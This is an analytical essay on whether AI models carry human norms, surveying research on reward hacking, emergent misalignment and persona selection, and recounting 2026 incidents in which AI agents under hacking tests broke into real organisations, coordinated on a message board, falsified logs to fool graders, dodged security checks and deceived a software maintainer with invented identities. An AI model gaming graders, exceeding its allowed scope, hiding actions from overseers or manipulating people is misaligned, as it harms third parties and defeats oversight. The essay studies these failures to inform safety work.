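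In results from 2026, models got round their own objections in the more mundane way that Xu expected. When GPT-5.6 Sol doubted whether one action was allowed in AISI's hacking tests, it took a different prohibited one, and Gemma 4 12B in *Unfinished-Bench* used a payment procedure that it knew was meant for another purpose. Both cases fit premise 2, since each model looked for another route when one was blocked. They are weaker evidence for premise 3, because Gemma recognised the problem with its second route and took it anyway. Its aversion to breaking the rule was too weak, which is a different fault from an aversion that the plan doesn't trigger.

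Ruan and colleagues' tests are a closer match, because some agents schemed without any sign of it in their reasoning. We would expect this if a model could reach a deceptive plan through steps that each look innocent, but also if models don't write down everything that influences them. The reasoning text alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

Researchers could test premise 3 more directly by giving a model the same problem in two forms. In one, the model would schedule requests to named reviewers, and the best schedule would get a risky request past them while they were busy. In the other, it would solve a routing problem with identical numbers and no mention of people. Researchers would then tell it what the numbers stood for and let it withdraw its answer. Solving the abstract version would prove nothing on its own, because the model could not tell from the numbers that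 people were involved. If the model kept its answer after learning what it meant, but refused to produce the same schedule when the reviewers were named from the start, that would be good evidence of an aversion that depends on the form of the problem.

None of these experiments tests Soares's premise 4, which is about how much a broader aversion to deception would impair a model. Apollo and OpenAI's training left o3 usable, but it didn't require o3 to look for deception in every abstract problem. A developer could measure the impairment by training a model to check its abstract solutions for effects on people and comparing its performance on games, routing and scheduling before and after. If performance fell only slightly, premise 4 would be in doubt for systems of that ability.

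Researchers could try to build detectors that look inside a model to predict when it is being strategically deceptive, without necessarily relying on its behaviour. To test such a detector, they need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have these examples. The shortage is especially serious for the kind of deception Soares describes, because a detector might correctly flag every familiar lie in a test set and still miss a plan that nobody has learned to recognise as deceptive.

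## Whether competence learned from people carries their norms

Soares's imaginary AI learned about deception only from its developers' penalties. A language model is trained on text about lying and cheating long before anyone trains it on a task, and most of the writers disapprove. It also learns its skills from people who mostly worked within rules, such as accountants who kept receipts and programmers who stayed out of other people's systems. Optimists infer that the model learns respect for rules and supervisors along with the skills. If they are right, learning to do the work gives a model a large internal cost K for breaking rules, and it matters less how well developers design their penalties.

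### Skills and the standards that belong to them

In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that some activities, which he called practices, cannot be separated from their standards. His examples include chess, farming and physics. A practice has internal goods, such as the strategic imagination that chess develops, which people can gain only by accepting its standards. It can also bring external goods, such as money and fame, which people can get in other ways.

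MacIntyre imagines an adult who teaches chess to an uninterested child by paying the child in candy, with extra for a win. As long as the child plays only for candy, they have every reason to cheat when it would work. Once they value the game itself, cheating defeats their purpose. Optimists hope that a model will resemble the child who has come to value chess, because it learned from people who cared about their work. A score-seeker resembles the child who plays for candy. But both children usually make legal moves, so a record of their games may not show which one values chess. MacIntyre was also writing about people who take part in a practice, whereas a system that predicts their writing may learn what they do without acquiring their reasons.

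*AI is easy to control* (2023), by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, applies the optimistic argument to language models. Belrose and Pope expect a model to understand human values long before it has dangerous abilities, because values have to be simple enough for children to learn within a few years and moral judgements appear throughout human writing. They also point out that parents have only crude tools for shaping their children's values, yet "most people do assimilate the values of their culture pretty well". They think developers should do better, since developers can adjust every connection in a network. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

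Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, is much more pessimistic. He thinks people absorb their culture's values mainly because evolution gave them a desire to fit in and imitate role models. He finds crediting parents with this almost as absurd as crediting them with their children's four-chambered hearts. If he is right, the success of human upbringing is little evidence about a system without those desires. But *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* says that today's language models, like people, have something like the "Approval Reward" behind much human morality, and that the dispute is over whether more powerful systems will have it too.

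Byrnes also argues that the optimistic essay applies only to AI trained much as language models are now. In the discussion, Belrose denied this, saying that developers could still adjust other kinds of network directly and run many controlled experiments on them. That reply supports the claim that developers could control such systems, but it doesn't support the argument from human practice, because a system that learned nothing from people would have no human norms to inherit.

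David Wheaton argued in 2023 that the order in which a model learns things also makes scheming unlikely. He points out that a pretrained model has concepts of following directions and behaving ethically before further training gives it strong goals. Whenever some other goal would lead to different behaviour, training pushes the model towards the intended one. A model that already understands the intended goal can adopt it, so nothing in training favours building and maintaining a substitute. He put the chance of this kind of deception in transformative AI below 1%.

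Wheaton's argument assumes that graders reward the intended goal whenever it conflicts with another goal. OpenAI's graders sometimes did the opposite, as when they rewarded the agent that copied a library it was supposed to recreate. Wheaton also sets aside models that manipulate people or exploit flaws just to get reward. The reply to Pope doesn't depend on schemers, so Wheaton being right about them would not undermine it.

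*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how norms might come with skills. It proposes that a model learns in pretraining to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the model behaves with users. If developers reward the model for replying like a knowledgeable professional, it should also adopt other traits that such professionals tend to have, including their scruples.

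Some evidence for this comes from research on GPT-4o, cited by Marks and colleagues, that found an internal pattern associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening or weakening the pattern changed how often the model misbehaved, and the pattern was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The misconduct seems to have drawn on a type of character the model had already learned from its training text.

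### What people do when a rule blocks the target

Human records also contain a great deal of evasion, some of it by competent people with no hostility towards anyone. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for Chicago teachers and administrators who had altered pupils' test answers. They searched for classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and for suspicious runs of identical answers. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary school classrooms each year, and found that it responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

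A teacher who corrects a pupil's test answers is gaming a specification, much like an AI agent that edits its own tests. The estimate gives optimists some support because it suggests that most teachers under the same pressure didn't cheat in this way. But it counts only cheating that left a statistical trace. A model that inherited the teachers' conduct exactly, and cheated in 4% of its jobs, would cheat 40,000 times in a million jobs.

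In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test. The cars used their full emission controls during the test, but released up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides on the road. According to the US Department of Justice, employees turned to the software after realising they couldn't design an engine that met the American limit and would still attract enough buyers. The deception took considerable engineering skill. Ofria's digital organisms evolved a cruder version of the same trick, behaving differently in his test environment.

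People can also lower a standard without noticing. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the years before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters, which the design did not allow for. After each safe return, engineers and managers accepted more damage. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" and concluded that most of them believed they were following the rules. A model that learned engineering from their documents could learn the relaxed standard as the correct one. It might then sincerely say that a forbidden action was permitted, as models sometimes did when AISI asked about their cheating.

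An optimist can answer that people wrote about these cases mainly to condemn them, and that developers select an honest character from everything the model has read. That answer is reasonable for ordinary conversation but less reassuring when evasion would help the model do its job. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business and maximise its profits. The model fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations to reduce its costs. Some human businesses do both, so a model could learn these methods while learning how to run a business.

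### What training for results does to inherited norms

Reinforcement learning can also produce skill without any human norms. Programs have become superhuman at chess and Go by playing against themselves, without studying human games. Such a program makes only legal moves because its software allows no others, so it has not learned to avoid illegal moves in a situation where it could make them.

Language-model agents fall somewhere between these programs and people. Marks and colleagues expect their account to be more complete the less a model learns in post-training, and they find mixed evidence on how much models learn at that stage. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, which suggests that post-training mostly brings out abilities a model already has. In another, small models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch. Developers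 used much more post-training in 2025. Marks and colleagues did not notice their account becoming less accurate that year, but they consider it plausible that it will.

Training can also alter values that a model acquired at an earlier stage. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tracked the model Olmo-3 through its post-training and found changes that its developers may not have intended. For example, the model became less safe after a stage in which it learned from comparisons between answers. The cause is unclear, so this doesn't show that rewarding results weakens norms.

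Sam Marks raised a more specific worry in a 2023 comment on Byrnes's post. He agreed that a model should have no difficulty imitating human moral judgements, but argued that this won't prevent it from learning to deceive evaluators if the reward systematically favours looking good to them over being good. On this view, a model's early understanding of the intended goal, which Wheaton relies on, gives no protection against a grader that rewards something else. The late version of o3, for example, could distinguish what its developers wanted from what its grader rewarded, and it mostly did what the grader rewarded.

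A system might mislead people while every character it simulates stays honest. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics, since Bob can truthfully say he doesn't know. Either way, the user ends up with the same false belief about what the system can tell them. If training rewarded the switch because it produced that belief, the switch would be functional deception, and a search for dishonest traits in either character would find nothing.

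### Bad code and bad character

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*, which shows that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior on unrelated ones. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some praised violence or proposed that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, and neither did a copy trained on secure code.

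In another version, the user explained that they needed insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the model did not become broadly misaligned. What the model learned therefore depended on what the code implied about its author.

The persona account explains this as a change in the model's beliefs about the character it is playing. A strict version treats each training example as evidence:

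odds of a malicious character after n examples = starting odds × (likelihood ratio)ⁿ

The likelihood ratio is how much more often a malicious character would give a particular answer than an honest character would. Suppose the model starts with a 1% probability that the Assistant is malicious. Suppose also that a malicious programmer would slip an unrequested flaw into half of their answers, and an honest one would do it by accident in 5%. The ratio is then 10, so one flawed example raises the probability to about 9%, two raise it to 50% and three to 91%. If the user asks for the flaw, an honest programmer would supply it as readily as a malicious one, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 1% however many examples the model sees.

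Taken literally, this account predicts that after 6,000 examples the model would be certain it is playing a villain, yet it gave ordinary answers most of the time. Incompetence or sarcasm could also explain bad code, so the examples may be evidence for several characters. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict version somewhat too strong.

Studies of emergent misalignment usually have another model rate each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment and once for coherence. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) follows a common rule, which counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that measured rates of misalignment depend on these thresholds, the choice of judge and the small set of questions. They tested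 eight models and 13 sets of training data, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways, which suggests that bad training does not always produce the same harmful character.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the basic effect but found it brittle. A few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but this depended largely on differences in response length. When the researchers evened out the lengths while keeping the content, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. A change that depends on such superficial features may not be a lasting change of character.

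### When a model knows that it is cheating

Betley and colleagues trained the model to imitate bad answers they had chosen. Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (November 2025) tested whether a model that discovered during reinforcement learning that cheating earns reward would become misaligned in the same way. The researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. One was to end the program before any test could fail, using the exit code that signals success. They then trained the model on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training that were known to be vulnerable to such cheats.

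The model's conduct in other tests got worse at about the point in training when it learned to cheat, although it was rewarded only for passing. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of runs. When they asked about its goals, its reasoning in half of the responses involved hiding hostile aims behind a friendly answer. Safety training based on ordinary conversations made it follow norms of good conduct in conversation, but it still broke them when it worked as an agent.

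The researchers then told the model in its reinforcement learning prompt that cheating on these tasks was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%. Marks and colleagues compare the technique to casting a child as the bully in a school play. Praising the child for playing that part teaches acting, without making the child a bully as praise for real bullying would.

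This result doesn't fit either side's view well. The boat in CoastRunners circled its lagoon without learning anything about dishonesty, because it had no information about what people disapprove of. Anthropic's model had learned from human text how people regard cheats. When it cheated, it already had a concept of the kind of character who cheats, and such characters also lie and sabotage. A model with no knowledge of human norms should have learned only the trick with exit codes.

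Optimists can therefore point out that the model's knowledge of norms affected its behavior well beyond the original tasks. If one kind of dishonesty can spread, honesty may spread too, and developers can influence which character the model adopts with a single sentence. But the same knowledge didn't stop the model from cheating once cheating was rewarded, and it made the consequences worse. Inoculation limited the spread but didn't reduce the cheating itself. Developers would still have to ensure that a model allowed to cheat in training doesn't assume customers allow it too.

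The persona account also implies that forbidding a cheat in the prompt while the grader still rewards it should do more damage than not mentioning the cheat, because each successful cheat is then stronger evidence of a character who disobeys. Developers who respond to cheating in ordinary training by adding prohibitions, without repairing the graders, may be creating this situation.

The experiment also links gaming a grader to deceiving a person. Earlier staged scenarios showed models deceiving people but couldn't show that gaming had caused it. Here the deception and sabotage appeared as the model learned to game its tests, and mostly disappeared when a sentence changed what the gaming meant. Pope expected an adversary only where alignment had already failed, but here alignment failed through training on ordinary programming tasks with bad graders. The result goes beyond the claim that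 a system can act adversarially without an adversarial goal, because this model's reasoning also described hostile goals.

The researchers had supplied the descriptions of cheats and chosen tasks that were easy to cheat on, so the rates don't predict what happens in normal training. Released models have also cheated in METR's and AISI's tests without obviously becoming malicious more generally. Developers may have prevented cheating from leading to broader malice, or the effect may be weaker when cheating is a small part of what a model learns.

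### Telling a carried norm from a known one

A model knows a norm if it can state the rule, apply it to cases and predict who would object. Li and colleagues' models showed such knowledge when they called most of their own violations unethical, as did some agents in the break-ins of 2026 when they wrote down ethical doubts before going ahead. A model carries a norm if the norm also affects its choices when breaking it would be advantageous. Many tests of values ask models about ethics, which measures only whether they know the norms.

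One way to test whether a model holds a norm or merely knows it is to change what the model believes its grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did. A model that holds a norm of honesty should keep its promises at a similar rate whatever the grader rewards. The late version of o3 instead changed how honest it was depending on what it believed the grader rewarded, as we would expect if it merely knew the norm. If the researchers had tested o3 only with a grader that rewarded honesty, it would have seemed to have a good character.

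Another test is to give an agent an impossible task under a rule that a stranger wrote, with no sign that anyone is checking. GLM 5.3's very low rate of violations in *Unfinished-Bench* is about what one would expect if the model had learned people's norms along with their competence. The researchers would also need to rule out that the model suspected it was being tested.

Neither test shows that the norm came with the skill, because developers also train models directly to follow rules. Researchers could test this by teaching two copies of a model the same new trade, such as bookkeeping, without instructions about conduct. One copy would learn from the records of careful bookkeepers and the other from rewards for balancing accounts in a simulator, until both were equally skilled. Researchers would then give both copies accounts that only an improper entry could balance. If the first copy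 reported the problem and the second made the entry, the first would have learned the norm from the records. Marks and colleagues cite a related result from 2026, in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse.

Researchers could then have the first copy practise in the simulator too, and repeat the test at intervals. If its conduct got worse only when the simulator rewarded improper entries, better graders would protect the norm. If it got worse even when every reward was deserved, practice for results would itself be weakening the norm. *It's Just a Small Weapon* reports mixed effects from ordinary coding practice, which suggests that the answer may differ from one norm to another.

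An agent that has learned the norms of its trade should also report a grader's mistake that benefits it, even if the report earns nothing. A child who has come to value chess will likewise point out that an opponent has miscounted in the child's favour. Developers who start rewarding such reports, as OpenAI has begun to do, will probably get more of them, but they will find it harder to tell whether an agent holds the norm or is reporting for the reward.

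## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents under test

A model may behave better than usual when it recognises that its norms are being tested. The break-ins that came to light in the summer of 2026 partly avoid this problem, because the testers were measuring how well agents could hack and had not planned to test whether they would obey. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic's models broke into real organisations that they mostly mistook for simulations, and agents in a British government test tried to deceive strangers.

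### A rule, an impossible task and a message board

OpenAI was running a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. The agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, who investigated the attack for METR and Redwood Research, the instructions made clear that the agent could use only the named vulnerability and that any other approach would fail. OpenAI needed this rule because it wanted to know whether a model could exploit that particular flaw, and a flag obtained another way would not show that.

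OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 95% of those in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and it asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used it to send over 70,000 messages and files.

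Roughly 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to part of the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents had probably been involved, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

Most of the agents on the board had tasks that nobody could do. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, or 22%, but that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from this group. Task for task, the unsolved ones came up about 47 times as often as the others:

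(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

This is consistent with agents looking for forbidden routes mainly when the permitted one fails, but the comparison was not controlled. Participation also rose with reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning that OpenAI allowed an agent. An agent with a hard task may simply have worked longer and had more time to come across the board.

The number of impossible tasks is also unclear. The benchmark's creators estimate that the permitted method cannot work for 30–40% of tasks, which is more than the 22% that no model has solved. Unless the estimate is too high, earlier models must have used another method to get some of the answers that were marked correct.

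### What the agents were after

Within hours, agents on the board had found a way to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. They could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they concluded that a grader would read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained without doing the task. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had no such grader. Agents spent days looking for ways to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face partly to learn how the grader worked.

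Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or infrastructure for general use | 66 |
| Exploring whatever they might find | 44 |
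| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

According to the same analysis, about 60 agents were mainly after the grader, and about 30 were mainly after solutions or earlier attempts. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. They hoped to find something interesting and share it.

The agents knew that the attack was not part of their task. They often wrote this down, and the investigators found none that had concluded otherwise. One admitted that the attack was out of scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part, and another decided not to delete or restart any of Hugging Face's machines, though it kept using credentials it had no right to.

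In an odder case, an agent asked the others whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. A second agent vetoed the email because it would be social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. The first agent accepted this, but the attack on the company's servers continued. The agents had evidently learned a norm against manipulating strangers, and it affected their choices much more than their norm against breaking into strangers' computers did.

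No agent alerted a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to do it. The set-up is partly to blame for the second reason, and Zhong and colleagues' agents cheated much less when they could hand a task back. But these agents had got past far harder obstacles than having no one to write to, and the investigators saw no sign that any had looked for a way to report.

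### Which kind of pursuit fits best

The agents did not behave as if they were pursuing the intended goal. An agent pursuing that goal would have wanted to exploit the named vulnerability and would have had no use for a faked success, from which OpenAI could learn nothing about the model's skill. Messages in the first hours were mostly about valid solutions, so some agents may have started out pursuing the intended goal. By 10 July, most messages were about ways to trick the grader.

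Literal-mindedness explains the break-ins even less well. The instructions named the only permitted method, so an agent that followed their wording would have reported that the method didn't work. These agents discussed the restriction at length and worked hard to get round it.

Score-seeking explains the most about the agents' behavior. An agent that wanted only the flag would have had no reason to make it look legitimate after obtaining it. The agents' efforts to do so make sense only given their false belief about what a grader would reward. The late version of o3 in Højmark and colleagues' experiment likewise behaved differently depending on what it believed about the grader. Unlike that experiment, the OpenAI attack had no comparison group of agents that expected nobody to read their records. If such a group had submitted its flags immediately, the case for score-seeking would be very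 strong.

There is little evidence that the agents were scheming. At least 20% of them aimed to tamper with the record of their actions, and whenever they gave a reason, it was to trick the grader. They showed no sign of trying to disguise their chains of thought, although a grader that read everything would have seen those too. They also tried to avoid automated security checks, usually when a check blocked their next step. Attempts to hide from people were rare and weak, such as giving malicious files harmless descriptions. The agent that coordinated much of the work on the board seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once the attack looked unlikely to help with its task, whereas an agent seeking power for later use would have had a strong reason to keep its access.

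The table also contains an example of instrumental convergence. Two-thirds of the agents sought credentials or infrastructure for general use, as Omohundro and Bostrom would have predicted. Nothing suggests that they sought these for any purpose beyond passing a test.

The attack also shows a weakness in Pope's argument about a technique that works 99% of the time, because the agents' failures did not stay separate. Suppose that each of 10,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way past a safeguard. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

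1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

If the agents can communicate, all 10,000 may soon know how to break in, whereas without communication the likely result is one or two breaches. On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract files from Hugging Face and another posted it on the board. The share of active agents taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%.

### Agents that gave up their own chances

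Some of these agents sacrificed their own scores, which a simple score-seeker would not do. Experiments to learn about the grader often risked ending the run of the agent conducting them. The coordinating agent had others recruit volunteers, mostly agents with little of their budget left, and the recruiters sometimes pressured them heavily. One volunteer with a very large budget left worried about wasting it but eventually agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

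Given that remark, much of the sacrifice is compatible with score-seeking. Many agents thought that merely having seen an unearned flag would disqualify them, so they believed they had little to lose. One agent that expected to pass was more careful. It had devised one of these experiments itself, but it cancelled its own part minutes before submitting, when it was more than 90% confident in its flag and put the risk of spoiling its result at over 10%.

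The explanation doesn't account for why agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, or why they rarely seemed to take from the board without contributing. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a successor with the same task and a larger budget.

OpenAI traces this to training, where it taught its models to delegate work to one another through an official tool. Agents sometimes also earned reward for collaborating through improvised channels. During one of the training runs behind the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious forms, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The agents may therefore have learned a habit of cooperating because it raised their scores, and continued even when it no longer did. Turner's account of reinforcement learning predicts such habits.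 Some agents may also have treated messages from others as instructions.

Score-seeking thus describes the agents' shared goal better than it describes each agent's motives. This is a problem for a developer who hopes to control agents by adjusting the score each one can get, because a penalty will not deter an agent that has given up on its own score.

### Where the two investigations differ

OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks online, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that they mainly wanted to understand the grader. Both count as reward hacking, but they call for different remedies. Keeping solutions off the internet would hinder an agent that wants to copy an answer, but would do little about one that already has an answer and wants to disguise where it came from. Wijk and colleagues' reading also better explains the behavior of agents given impossible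 tasks, since many of these agents were already very confident that no solution existed.

The reports also describe the tampering differently. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 (about 7%) of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. All were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler tampering. Both statements may be true if the graders and monitors used records other than these transcripts, but someone who read only OpenAI's report would not learn that agents had falsified any transcripts.

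OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Its own chronology suggests the combination was less rare. Agents had been leaving each other messages in a similar way since May. On 27 June, staff linked a security alert to agents that were working on the same benchmark and using an improvised message board, and decided the run did not need to stop. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

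The investigation had other limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the research model that had carried out most of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that they thought about this while drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

The most serious limitation is that the investigators relied on AI to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process). They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no sign that it had lied, but were not confident that they would have caught it. They also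 had no time to check the table of motives closely, so the difference between 97 and 89 should carry little weight. The agents' long effort to disguise flags they already had is better evidence, because it appears in their messages and actions as well as in a classifier's summary of their reasons.

### Models that took real targets for a simulation

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations. In each, the model had to retrieve a flag from a fictional target. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where the model could look. But the model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the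 company that had built the tests.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company whose web address matched the fictional target's name, in four runs | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems | Considered that the attack might be real, then decided that it was in a simulation |
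| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models did not begin by breaking a rule. Their task was to attack another system, and they had been misinformed about which systems were real. When the evidence changed, Opus 4.7 reasoned in two of its four runs that the real company must be part of the exercise. This is close to literal-mindedness, since nothing in the prompt excluded real companies, although anyone who had set the task would have wanted the model to stop.

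Mythos 5 is harder to classify. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing the software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then found reasons to think that the internet was fake, including that the systems gave the year as 2026. It never reconsidered this conclusion, even when real machines began to install the software. This may have been an honest mistake, because such tests often include realistic details and the prompt had said that there was no internet. But the mistake also allowed the model to continue its task.

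Researchers could test whether the task influenced the model's conclusion by giving two copies of the model the same clues about whether their surroundings were real or simulated. One copy could finish its task only if the surroundings were simulated, and the other only if they were real. If each copy reached the conclusion that let it finish, that would suggest the task had influenced how it interpreted the clues. Such influence would weaken any safeguard that depends on a model noticing that its actions have real consequences.

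Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Still, it thinks Mythos 5 went to unacceptable lengths, whatever the model believed about its surroundings. To publish the software, the model needed an account, which required an email address. To get the email address, it tried to get a phone number, and then money to pay for one. Anthropic is somewhat encouraged that the most recent of the three models was the one that stopped, but warns that three isolated incidents with different targets are not a controlled comparison.

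Anthropic's first search had missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, adds a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other cases as serious. This is some evidence that such break-ins are rare outside hacking tests, although it again relies on a model to judge the conduct of its own family. Anthropic has sought an independent review from METR. METR's November report on Anthropic is separate from its work on the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

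### Deception aimed at strangers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models in late July, with the developers' misuse filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these in one of its 35 runs, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site that later agents found and used.

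In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

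AISI calls the deception "a by-product of pursuing the task". AISI is right that the agent had no separate goal of deceiving anyone, but "by-product" makes the deception sound accidental. By Ward and colleagues' test, the agent intended to mislead the maintainer, because it would have had no reason to use false identities if approval had been certain. The agent also changed its methods when they met resistance, which the robot hand could not do.

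It is less certain that the agent meant to deceive a real person. AISI's evidence so far is mixed, and it cannot yet tell when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise, it would still have been trying to deceive, but we would learn less from that about how it treats people.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name suggests the genie of folklore, who grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. It describes AISI's agents fairly well, because nobody had told them not to manipulate people, but it describes OpenAI's agents poorly, because they had been told clearly which method was permitted.

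### How much the tests' design explains

Several people have blamed the tests. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* calls each condition that Anthropic's incidents shared "a design decision". That is fair for the choice to run models without their usual safeguards, but less so for the internet connection, which Anthropic says neither it nor its partner knew about. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise says the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". The testers largely agree that they played a part. AISI accepts that its choices enabled the behaviour to some degree, and Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had stated which systems were in scope.

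This criticism points to problems that testers can fix. Every agent involved had a task that called for hacking, so an attack was a much more obvious step than it would be for an agent preparing a spreadsheet. None had the safeguards that customers' agents have, and OpenAI found that those safeguards could greatly reduce the tendency to attack outside systems. AISI has seen no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. An estimate of how often agents attack strangers in ordinary work would be far too high if it were based on these incidents.

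But the design does not explain why agents in the same test behaved differently. One of OpenAI's agents saw what the others were doing and did not join in. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 acted against real people in about a fifth of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe they could not succeed within the rules, which AISI thinks probably encouraged them to break the rules. In other runs, though, agents broke the rules even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

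Some of the same faults occur in ordinary work, where people set impossible tasks, forget to mention limits and give agents wrong information about the systems they are using. The OpenAI agent that tried to reach the internet in May had only been asked to complete a spreadsheet. AISI had not told its agents to avoid social engineering, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. Testers can easily add such an instruction, but agents may ignore it. OpenAI's agents ignored an equally plain instruction about how to do their task, then spent days trying to hide that they had done so.
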